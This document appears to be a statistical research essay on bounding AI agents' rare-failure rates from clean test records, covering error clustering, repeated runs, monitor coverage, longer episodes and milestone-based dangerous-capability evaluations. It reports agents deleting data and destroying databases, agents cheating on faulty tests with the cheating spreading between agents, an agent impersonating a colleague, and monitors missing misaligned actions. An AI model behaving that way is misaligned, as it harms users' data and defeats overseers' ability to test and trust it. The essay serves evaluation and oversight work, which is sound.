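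Other collections give similar numbers, but they count errors differently. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human-labelled steps from 1,000 runs. Unsuccessful runs averaged between 5 and 16 steps, depending on the benchmark. Multiplying average run length by the share of incorrect steps gives about 3.1 to 7.6 incorrect steps per unsuccessful run, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 per successful run. The labelling rule raises these numbers, because after an error every step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

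Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators mark the errors in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more. Each run had one critical error that caused the failure. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), while 104 persisted to the end and 22 went unrepaired but had no effect. Whether to count a repaired error depends on the type of failure, since an agent can correct a draft but can't take back a sent email. Without the repaired errors, the average is 3.5 per run.

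Neither average is an estimate of b for safety failures. The sample contains only runs that failed their task, but b also covers runs that succeeded despite a failed step, of which Rahman and colleagues found 343. Those runs probably contain fewer errors, so leaving them out makes the average too high. The errors were also mostly ordinary mistakes, such as counting four search results as two, and it is hard to see how these could show whether an agent that deletes one wrong file will delete others.

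The rule for counting failures can affect the count more than the agent's behaviour does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Counting only the renaming and the misdirected message gives two failed steps, but counting every turn based on the false belief gives more than 80.

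The same paper reports on 95 failed runs, which a language model annotated. The median gap between an error and its visible result was 67% of the run. In a 50-step episode, counting every step in that gap as failed would give about 33 failures.

### Harmful actions

A limited search found no direct measurement of how harmful actions bunch within an episode. The four closest datasets don't give a usable value of b.

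*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels 978 risky steps in 430 unsafe runs, an average of 2.3 per run. It labels only failures with serious consequences, such as wrong payments or leaked data. But 400 of the runs are synthetic, and the researchers chose to insert risks at one to three points in each, so the average mostly reflects how they built the dataset.

The annotators for *OS-Sentinel* (2025), which covers agents that operate phones, marked only the first unsafe step in each run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models how agents move between five levels of risk, using 2,375 transitions from 285 runs. A run that reaches the "violated" level always stays there. Because that level describes the status of the run, the apparent λ = 1 doesn't show whether the agent did anything else harmful.

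In a separate safety audit of their runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. They don't report how many runs these came from. b would be 1 if each action came from a different run, and 5 if they all came from 13 runs. Many occurred late in long runs, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources to keep going. That need could easily last several steps and lead to more than one deletion.

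Task errors are also a poor proxy for harmful actions, because an agent can delete the wrong directory and still make progress on its task. In the audit, 54% of the unsafe actions were at steps that the ordinary labels marked as correct.

### What the figures would mean for 100 clean episodes

The table applies these numbers to the example of 100 clean episodes of 50 steps. It is only an illustration, since the values of b come from other agents and mostly from ordinary mistakes.

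| Assumed pattern of failures | b | Effective steps | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed step per failing episode | 1 | 5,000 | 0.059% |
| As in software engineering | 2.8 | 1,760 | 0.17% |
| As in the 50 failed runs, without repaired errors | 3.5 | 1,420 | 0.21% |
| As in computer use | 7.5 | 660 | 0.45% |
| Every step fails for 67% of the episode | 33.5 | 150 | 2.0% |
| Every step fails | 50 | 100 | 2.95% |

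With the measured λ, the Klotz model gives lower bounds of 0.10% for software engineering and 0.14% for computer use, because λ does not capture errors scattered through a run.

The bounds based on b need at least two adjustments, in opposite directions. One is for episode length, because the labelled runs averaged only about 30 steps. If the number of failed steps grows in proportion to length, b for a 50-step episode would be 4.7 in software engineering and 12 in computer use, which would raise the bounds to 0.28% and 0.72%.

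On the other hand, rare failures should fall in the same episode by coincidence less often. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a language model classified about 45% of the errors as fresh mistakes and the rest as consequences of earlier ones, which gives about 2.2 errors per fresh mistake. If a failing episode contained one rare failure and its consequences, b would be 2.2 and the bound 0.13%. This estimate is rough because a second model often disagreed about which errors were fresh.

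For ordinary mistakes, a bound between 0.1% and 0.7% seems reasonable, provided that steps which merely continue an earlier error don't all count as failures. A bound of 0.06% looks too low and 3% too high. For harmful actions, a tester without other evidence should keep the 2.95% bound. The software and computer-use runs came from 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and b may be higher or lower for newer ones.

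### How to measure b

A study to measure b would label every step of every run, including steps in successful runs and steps after a first failure. Runs would continue after a failure whenever they would in real use, so the agent would have to be tested where it can do no real damage. Reviewers would judge harm separately from progress on the task. They would also record whether each failure was new or resulted from an earlier one, and whether the agent repaired it, so that others could recalculate b under a different rule.

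The study should also count the agent's chances to do harm. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) analyses violations per safety-critical opportunity instead of per step. An agent that had access to only one database in each run couldn't have deleted two, so a b of 1 there would be weak evidence about an agent with access to twenty. The same paper points out that individually permitted actions can add up to an unacceptable result, which step-by-step labels would miss.

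*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) advises researchers to preserve the boundaries and order of conversations, the reset policy and any identifiers that link related results. Knowing which task each run attempted is especially useful for estimating b, because researchers with several runs of each task can estimate how much of the bunching comes from hard tasks and how much from one failure leading to another.

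Calculating b takes only a division, but predicting it for longer episodes requires a model of how failures develop. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) describes models in which the chance of success depends on earlier outcomes, changes abruptly at some point, or follows a hidden state that evolves during the interaction. These models can fit the same short runs about equally well and still give different predictions for long ones.

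Measuring b is difficult mainly because it requires many failures. If 1% of episodes fail, collecting 50 failing episodes takes about 5,000 episodes. A tester who ran 5,000 episodes of equal length and saw no failures could put p below 0.06% without knowing b. Measuring b is therefore practical mainly where failures are more common, such as in an earlier version of the agent, a weaker model or deliberately difficult tasks. A value of b from such a source needs the same justification as a borrowed ICC.

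Even 50 failing episodes may give an imprecise average, because one episode with 40 failed steps adds 0.8 to b. A cautious tester would use an upper confidence limit for b instead of the average. Multiplying a 95% limit on b by a 95% limit on Q and dividing by the number of steps gives a bound on p. This bound is only guaranteed to have 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong.

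## Whether episodes are independent and failures are noticed

When a tester multiplies a bound on Q by b, any error in the bound carries over to the result. The bound, about 3/N, assumes that the N episodes are independent and that the tester would have noticed a failure in any of them. The tester can't tell from a clean record whether these assumptions are true.

### Several runs of the same task

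Developers often run an agent several times on each task because language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the 100 episodes are five runs each of 20 tasks, which the tester picked at random from the kind of work the agent will do.

If each task either always or never makes the agent fail, the first run of a task determines the results of the other four, so the test contains only 20 independent trials. The 95% upper bound on Q for new tasks is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. If the choice of task makes no difference, all 100 runs count as independent trials and the bound is 2.95%. For cases in between, the tester can apply the design effect to the runs of each task. An ICC of 0.5 between repeated runs gives a design effect of 3, so the 100 runs count as about 33 independent runs and the bound is 8.6%.

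Running 100 different tasks once each would give a bound of 2.95% whatever the ICC. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the same advice for estimating success rates. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

(variance between tasks)/n + (variance between runs of one task)/(nT).

If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term is the same however the tester divides them, so more tasks are always better than more repeats. For example, if there are 400 runs and tasks vary five times as much as repeated runs do, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with 10 tasks run 40 times each.

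Failure rates can differ greatly between real tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated reached 30%. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule (counting each agent once per round). A tester who had used only the second problem would have seen no failures, despite the cheating on the first.

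### Fixed tasks and new tasks

The 13.9% bound is for new tasks. If the claim is only about the average failure probability over the same 20 tasks, the 2.95% bound still holds, however much the tasks differ:

1. Let q be the probability that a run of a particular task contains a failure. If runs of the same task are independent, all five are clean with probability (1 − q)^5.
2. The chance that all 100 runs are clean is the product of these terms for the 20 tasks.
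3. A product of numbers with a given average is largest when the numbers are equal. The chance of a clean record is therefore at most (1 − q̄)^100, where q̄ is the average of q over the 20 tasks.
4. If q̄ is above 2.95%, this chance is below 5%.

Differences in failure rates between tasks only make this bound more conservative. If two of the tasks each fail 30% of the time and the others never fail, q̄ is 3% and the chance of a clean record is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If every task failed 3% of the time, that chance would be 4.8%.

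A company that will use the agent equally often for each of these 20 tasks can therefore claim 2.95%. But a company that will give it new tasks of the same kind has to allow for the chance that the tester happened to pick 20 safe ones.

The test must also match the mix of tasks in real use. If the tester had run one task 81 times and the other 19 once each, the bound on the equally weighted average would rise to 13.9%, because most of the runs would cover only a twentieth of the work.

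One task may be very unreliable even when the average failure rate is low. Strigini and Littlewood note that users often want to know both that a system's average failure rate is low and that no single environment makes it much worse. Five clean runs of each task are very weak evidence on the second point, as the table shows.

| Claim | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average over these 20 tasks | 100 | 2.95% |
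| New tasks, with an ICC of 0.5 | 33 | 8.6% |
| New tasks, whatever the ICC | 20 | 13.9% |
| The worst of these 20 tasks | 5 | 45% |

One of Vaid's results has a similar structure. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 could see a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. Most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems with six runs each. If this one did too, the upper bound on the model's average cheating rate is 3.5% for those 14 problems but 19.3% for new problems of the same kind.

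### How similar repeated runs are

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC between repeated runs on GAIA's research questions. They ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question.

| GAIA questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| Level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| Level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

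For 20 tasks with five clean runs each, the lowest and highest of these values would give bounds of 6.4% and 11.5% for new tasks. On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, seven models from five developers all had an ICC between 0.67 and 0.77.

The paper presents a high ICC as desirable because it means that an agent behaves consistently. But a consistent agent gives much the same result each time it repeats a task, so a tester learns little about new tasks from the extra runs.

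These figures describe right and wrong answers, so applying them to rare failures has the problems already described with borrowing an ICC. The lowest value comes from the questions that GPT-4o almost never answered correctly, which fits the earlier finding that the ICC can fall as an outcome becomes rarer. But an agent might fall into the same trap in a task on every run, and the ICC for that kind of failure would then be close to 1. A tester who doesn't know how serious failures repeat should use 13.9%.

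An ICC estimated from only a few repeats is also likely to be too high. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the task averages as the variance between tasks, and an average of two runs still contains a lot of chance variation. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64.

### Choosing the right unit

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this kind of adjustment from the social sciences to language-model testing. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), recommends grouping results by "the unit of randomization", meaning whatever the tester picked at random. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the unit is the passage.

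On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was 3.05 times as large after this correction, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems, each given in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. One formula that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend relies on that assumption, although their published intervals appear not to. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the published interval extends 8.7 percentage points either side of the estimate, whereas the formula would give 1.4 points.

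Miller's corrected standard error is zero when there are no failures, but the advice about units still applies. The right unit can be larger than a task. If the tester picked four software projects at random and took five tasks from each, the 100 runs might amount to only four trials. The upper bound on Q for new projects would then be 52.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues identified small-sample problems, and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses models that estimate how difficult each test question is and split up the sources of variance. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, this report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" across a broader population of similar questions. This is the same distinction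 as between fixed and new tasks. But like an ICC estimate, these models need failures in the data.

### Many runs of one model

All 100 episodes use the same model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. They therefore amount to a single trial for a claim about AI models in general, but sharing weights does not make them a single trial for a claim about this model.

Tosses of a bent coin are independent even though they all use the same coin. The bend affects the probability of heads, and no toss changes the bend. In the same way, the weights help determine Q, the quantity the tester wants to bound. Strigini and Littlewood likewise treat runs of ordinary software as independent trials with a fixed failure probability, although a program carries its defects into every run.

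A tester who doesn't know Q will expect more failures after seeing one, because the failure is evidence about Q. This change in expectation doesn't mean that one run affected another.

The runs' shared weights do matter if the claim extends to another model. After retraining, the old runs are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the old and new versions behave alike. Runs can also share temporary conditions. If all 100 happened on one afternoon when every tool was working, they provide little evidence about how the agent behaves during an outage, which could affect many runs at once.

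### Agents that see each other's work

In Vaid's main experiments, agents can read each other's work, so one run can affect another. When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

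Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap could reflect agents influencing their neighbours rather than the reverse. But in a separate experiment that changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% with no accepted cheats to 86% with one.

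When behaviour spreads like this, the network is the independent trial. Suppose a tester runs 12 networks of 256 agents without planting a cheater, and none of the agents cheats. The upper bound on the chance that cheating breaks out in a network is then 22.1%. If an outbreak reaches 30% of a network's agents on average, up to 6.6% of all agents could cheat. This is the same calculation as p = Qb/m, with networks in place of episodes and agents in place of steps. Treating the 3,072 agents as independent would give an upper bound of only 0.098% on the share that cheat.

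Isolating the test runs makes them independent, but the bound on the failure rate then applies only to agents working alone. A model that rarely cheats alone could pass such a test and still cheat often in a team.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case, outside a planned experiment, in which agents found a message board and bad behaviour seems to have spread among them through it. How strongly it spread is unclear, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

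### Failures that go unnoticed

A record can also be clean because nobody noticed the failures. Let s be the probability that the tester notices a failing episode. Strigini and Littlewood call this the coverage of the test "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each run failed. The bound then changes as follows:

1. An episode fails with probability Q, and the tester notices the failure with probability s, so each episode has probability Qs of appearing in the record as a failure.
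2. The chance that N independent episodes all appear clean is (1 − Qs)^N.
3. The usual calculation therefore gives a bound on Qs of about 3/N.
4. Dividing by s gives

Q ≤ 3/(Ns).

Checking N episodes with coverage s therefore gives about the same bound on Q as checking Ns episodes perfectly. For 100 clean episodes, the upper bound is 3.3% if the tester notices 90% of failing episodes, 5.9% if the tester notices half, and 29.5% if the tester notices a tenth. If s is below about 3%, 100 clean episodes don't limit Q.

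Checkers often miss failures because they examine only part of the result. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a program that sorts a list. A checker that confirms only that the output is in order won't detect a missing item. Similarly, a checker that only runs a coding agent's tests won't detect that the agent deleted somebody else's files.

They also discuss checking a program against a second one built for the same purpose. If both contain the same mistake, their outputs agree and the comparison misses the failure. Something similar could happen when one language model monitors another that had similar training.

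Failures that come in groups may be easier to notice. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing each failed step, they will notice 20% of episodes with one failed step but 89% of episodes with ten. For 100 clean episodes of 50 steps, the bound on p would be 0.30% if b is 1 and 0.66% if every failing episode has ten failed steps. The second bound is about twice the first, but it would be ten times the first with perfect detection. The 89% and 0.66% figures assume that the reviewer's misses are independent, but someone who misunderstands the first failed step may well misunderstand the rest.

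A clean record contains no information about s, so the tester has to measure it separately, for example by inserting known failures and counting how many the checker catches. If it catches 50 out of 50, s is at least 94% with 95% confidence, and the bound on Q for 100 clean episodes rises only to 3.1%. The combined bound again has only 90% confidence. The method works only if the inserted failures are as hard to notice as real ones.

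Another way to look for missed failures is to examine runs that the checker passed. Vaid used an automatic detector, then had language models read everything it flagged and a random 10% of the rest. If careful readers examined 10% of 5,000 unflagged runs and found nothing, at most 0.6% of the unflagged runs would contain a missed failure. This bound doesn't depend on s, but it assumes the readers miss nothing.

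### Tens of millions of monitored runs

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of runs by coding agents inside the company and found none at its highest severity level. If we cautiously take N as 10 million and assume for now that the runs are independent, the bound on Q for failures of that severity depends on s as follows.

| Share of such failures that the monitoring catches | 95% upper bound on Q |
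|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,300 |

With this many runs, even poor monitoring gives a low upper bound on the rate of severe failures, as long as it has some chance of catching each kind. But if the monitoring can't recognise a certain kind at all, s is zero for that kind, and another 10 million clean runs wouldn't lower the bound on its rate.

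To test a new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI could replay only situations it already knew about, so the test can't show how many failures originally escaped notice.

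Several other doubts remain however large N becomes. OpenAI said less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the monitoring. If that means one run in 1,000, and all of those runs could have failed, the bound for all traffic would be about 1 in 1,000, over 3,000 times the bound for perfectly monitored runs. The unmonitored runs are probably not that bad, but we can't rule that out from the monitored runs if the two groups differ.

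The runs also come from one company's staff and projects. Suppose, for illustration, that they came from 2,000 working setups, each of which either always or never led to a severe failure. The bound for a new setup would be 0.15%, or 1 in 670. If OpenAI's staff keep doing the same mix of work with the same agents, the argument for fixed tasks applies and the much lower bound still holds. Customers with different work can't rely on that lower bound, and neither can OpenAI after it replaces the model.

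Many of the runs may also have had no opportunity to cause the most severe harm. If only one run in 10,000 had the necessary access (again an invented figure), the record would contain about 1,000 relevant runs. Even with perfect monitoring, the bound for those runs would be 0.3%.

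## Claims about longer episodes and tasks tested in parts

Long episodes are slow and expensive to run, so developers may test an agent on shorter tasks than it will do in real use. Suppose an agent completes 100 episodes of 50 steps without a failure, and its developer wants to give it 500-step tasks. The 2.95% bound on Q applies to 50-step episodes. Any claim about 500-step episodes also needs an assumption about steps 51 to 500, which the agent never took in the test.

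### Ten times the length

The simplest assumption is that every step has the same failure probability and that the steps are independent. The probability of at least one failure in 500 steps is then at most

1 − 0.05^(500/5,000) = 25.9%.

The assumption of a constant rate matters more here than the assumption of independence. We can divide the long episode into ten blocks of 50 steps and assume only that no block is more likely to contain a failure than a 50-step episode in the test. Each block then has at most a 2.95% chance of containing a failure. The chance of a failure in at least one block is at most the sum of these ten chances, 29.5%, however the blocks depend on each other.

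If later blocks can be riskier, the record gives no bound on the failure rate of longer episodes. Suppose an agent's context holds only 60 steps, after which the agent loses its original instructions and soon makes a serious mistake. It could pass any number of 50-step tests and still fail every 500-step episode.

A tester can avoid the assumption by running long episodes instead. Ten clean episodes of 500 steps also contain 5,000 steps, and they support a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%, regardless of how the failure rate changes during an episode. However, the bound for short tasks is then also 25.9%, much looser than 2.95%. Long episodes are the better test for someone who mainly cares about 500-step tasks.

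Results from long episodes are easier to apply to shorter ones. If the agent stops after 25 steps, it can only make the failures it would have made in the first half of a 50-step episode, so the bound of about 3/N still holds. If steps were independent and the failure rate constant, the bound would halve to 1.5%. Without those assumptions it can't be lowered, because all the failures might come in the first 25 steps.

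### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The best evidence on this question comes from the research organisation METR, which compares agents' success on tasks with how long the tasks take humans. The data cover task completion, not rare harmful actions.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them fails the whole task. Under this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. METR estimated these two lengths at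 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used the Weibull model, in which the negative logarithm of the success probability is proportional to the task's length raised to a power k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI models were all below 1, mostly around 0.6.

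The example depends heavily on k. After a hundred clean episodes, the negative logarithm of the probability of completing 50 steps without failure is at most about 0.03, and making the episode ten times as long multiplies this limit by 10^k.

| k | Failure rate during an episode | 95% upper bound for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | 11.2% |
| 1 | Constant | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | Rises | 61.2% |
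| 2 | Rises faster | 95.0% |

Taking 0.6 from METR's data and claiming 11.2% would be a mistake, because METR's tasks are ones that agents often fail, whereas a clean record is about failure probabilities below a few per cent. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), states that the dataset is too small to measure confidently the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below a level such as 95%. Ord compares the Weibull model with METR's curve, which fits about equally well. But the task length for 99% success is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull model as under METR's curve.

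METR also measures length in human minutes, which may not be proportional to the number of steps an agent takes. Harmful actions could follow a different pattern from ordinary task failures. Many of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found came late in long runs, which suggests that their rate, if anything, rises.

### What a falling rate might mean

The overall failure rate can fall as episodes go on even if the rate within each task stays constant. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of its steps on half of its tasks and never fails on the rest. At the first step, the overall rate is 5%. After ten steps without a failure, only about a quarter of the remaining failure-free episodes involve the difficult tasks, so the overall rate has fallen to 2.6%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

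*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an overall curve with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task. The overall curve is therefore enough to predict average performance on the same mix of tasks, but someone who will use the agent for only one type of task may find that the rate doesn't fall at all.

METR ran its agents several times on each task, so Zhao could estimate how much tasks differ by checking how often two runs of the same task both succeeded. After allowing for these differences, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task and some evidence that they rise. The evidence for a rise was strongest in METR's older data, where all five leading models showed one. In the newer data, Zhao could test five leading models on runs from separate batches, and three showed a rise. None of the ten leading models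 showed a rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured, not estimated, human times.

These results depend on the assumption that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on the model Qwen3-8B with chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplied its current number by the next entry in one list and added the next entry in the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, and the model did 100 tasks of each length, eight times each.

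The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three more experiments, including one on a different model, gpt-oss-20b, gave similar results. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs with the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), far fewer than is usual in studies of long contexts. An agent's longer tasks may also come with longer instructions and more files, which could make the agent more likely to fail from the first step.

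This is a problem for the 25.9% and 29.5% bounds, because both assume that the first 50 steps of a long episode are as safe as a complete 50-step episode. The experiments show that this assumption can fail badly even when the steps are identical. They used two open models on arithmetic, so they don't show how large the effect would be for agents.

Zhao recommends running the same task at two lengths and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed step. A tester who saw no failures at either length would have nothing to compare and would have to apply this check to more common errors.

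### Starting from the middle

The tester could also divide the 500-step task into ten parts and prepare the files and context that the agent would have at the start of each one. Ten runs of each part would again take 100 episodes and 5,000 steps, but they would cover every stage of the task.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derived a bound for tests of this kind. They were interested in systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors, where engineers may be unable to test all the components together. Their bound doesn't assume that components fail independently. If a failure in any component makes the whole system fail, the upper bound at error level α is

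ln(1/α)/(number of tests of the least-tested component).

With ten clean runs of each part, the 95% bound for the whole task is 3.0/10 = 30%, almost the same as the 29.5% from adding up ten blocks. The tester no longer has to assume that later blocks are as safe as the first, but does have to assume that the agent behaves the same from a prepared state as it would after reaching that state by itself.

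Zhao's arithmetic tasks show how testing a long task in parts can go wrong. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate in each group of six steps was only 1.4% to 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. But few runs of the full 48-step task reached the last group without an error. Testing only from prepared states would have missed much of the risk in the second half.

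The developer can make the assumption more realistic by using the agent the way it was tested. Each part of the work would be a separate run, and a person or program would check the result before the next run starts. The bound for the whole task would still be about 30%.

### When a clean record means no successes

Evaluators also test a task in parts when they want to know whether an agent can do something dangerous. In these tests they count the agent's successes, so a clean record means the agent never succeeded.

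Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues used this approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided tasks related to self-proliferation, such as acquiring resources, into milestones that the agent had to pass in order. They ran the agent ten times at each milestone, starting it from a state they had prepared. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and both Gemini 1.0 models in the published results failed all ten unaided runs at each of them.

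From these 40 failures, they calculated that the probability of completing the whole task in one try was below 1 in 2,700 (a 97.5% Bayesian credible bound, with a uniform prior for each milestone). In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used the same record to look for the largest number of attempts at which an agent that keeps trying still has at most a 1% probability of completing the task, with 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

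Suppose first that any failure sends the agent back to the beginning:

1. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, all 40 test runs fail with probability (1 − p)^40. This equals 2.5% when p is 8.81%. (Unequal probabilities with the same chance of a clean record would have a smaller product.)
2. The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then p^4, or about 1 in 16,600.
3. In B attempts, a series of four successes can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives B − 3 possibilities. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3)p^4.
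4. This is below 1% as long as B is no more than 169.

Adding up the possibilities slightly overstates the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer-assisted proof to raise the limit to 185 attempts and to show that their method can't support 186.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10 attempts, because the four successes it needs don't have to be consecutive. At a p of 8.81%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.82% in 10 attempts but 1.2% in 11.

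Agents that can save files, install software or open accounts probably keep much of their progress, so 10 is the safer number to use. The difference is much larger in longer campaigns. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failed test runs an evaluator would need to keep the risk at or below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task. They get about 1,200 if every failure erases all progress and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

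### What multiplication assumes

All these limits depend on multiplying the milestones' success probabilities. For this to be valid, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require that every attempt at a milestone in real use be no more likely to succeed than an attempt at it in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign and whatever the agent remembers or has saved. An agent that learns from its failures could break this condition. The researchers also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route to the goal.

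A cap on the average success probability isn't enough, as one of their examples shows. A task has two milestones, and the agent gets two attempts and keeps its progress. The outcome depends on one hidden cause, such as whether a website the agent needs is available or blocked for the whole campaign. With probability r every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails.

1. A tester who starts a new campaign for each run will find that the agent passes each milestone with probability r.
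2. Multiplying the two gives r² as the chance of completing the task.
3. But an agent that has passed one milestone is in a campaign where every attempt succeeds, so it is certain to pass the other.
4. The true chance of completing the task is therefore r.

If r is 8.81%, multiplication gives 0.78%, about an eleventh of the true figure. With four milestones, it gives 1 in 16,600, when the true chance is about 1 in 11. In both cases, an agent would have a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 test runs, so the record is not evidence for or against such a cause.

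The prepared states may also be unrealistic. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone method makes estimates less variable but biases them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the paper as reporting that the method can understate how often agents complete the whole task. When the capability is dangerous, an underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate. The method may understate success because an agent doing the whole task can choose a route that suits it, while an agent starting from a prepared state has to continue along a route someone else chose.

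Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives a bound that holds even if there is a hidden cause. They show that if a system fails only when all its components fail together, the bound is ln(1/α) divided by the total number of component tests. In a capability test, passing a milestone corresponds to a component failure. For 40 failed runs at 97.5% confidence, the bound on the probability of completing the task in one pass is ln(40)/40, or 9.2% (8.8% with the exact formula).

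Forty failed tries at the whole task would give the same bound, so dividing the task into milestones doesn't lower it. The bound is about 1,500 times as high as the one from multiplication. An evaluator can justify the lower figure only with evidence from outside the record that passing one milestone doesn't make the next one easier.

Without such evidence, an evaluator would need 368 failed runs to show that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in one pass. The evaluator could split these runs among the milestones in any way, or use them all on one, because an agent that can't pass that milestone can't complete the task.
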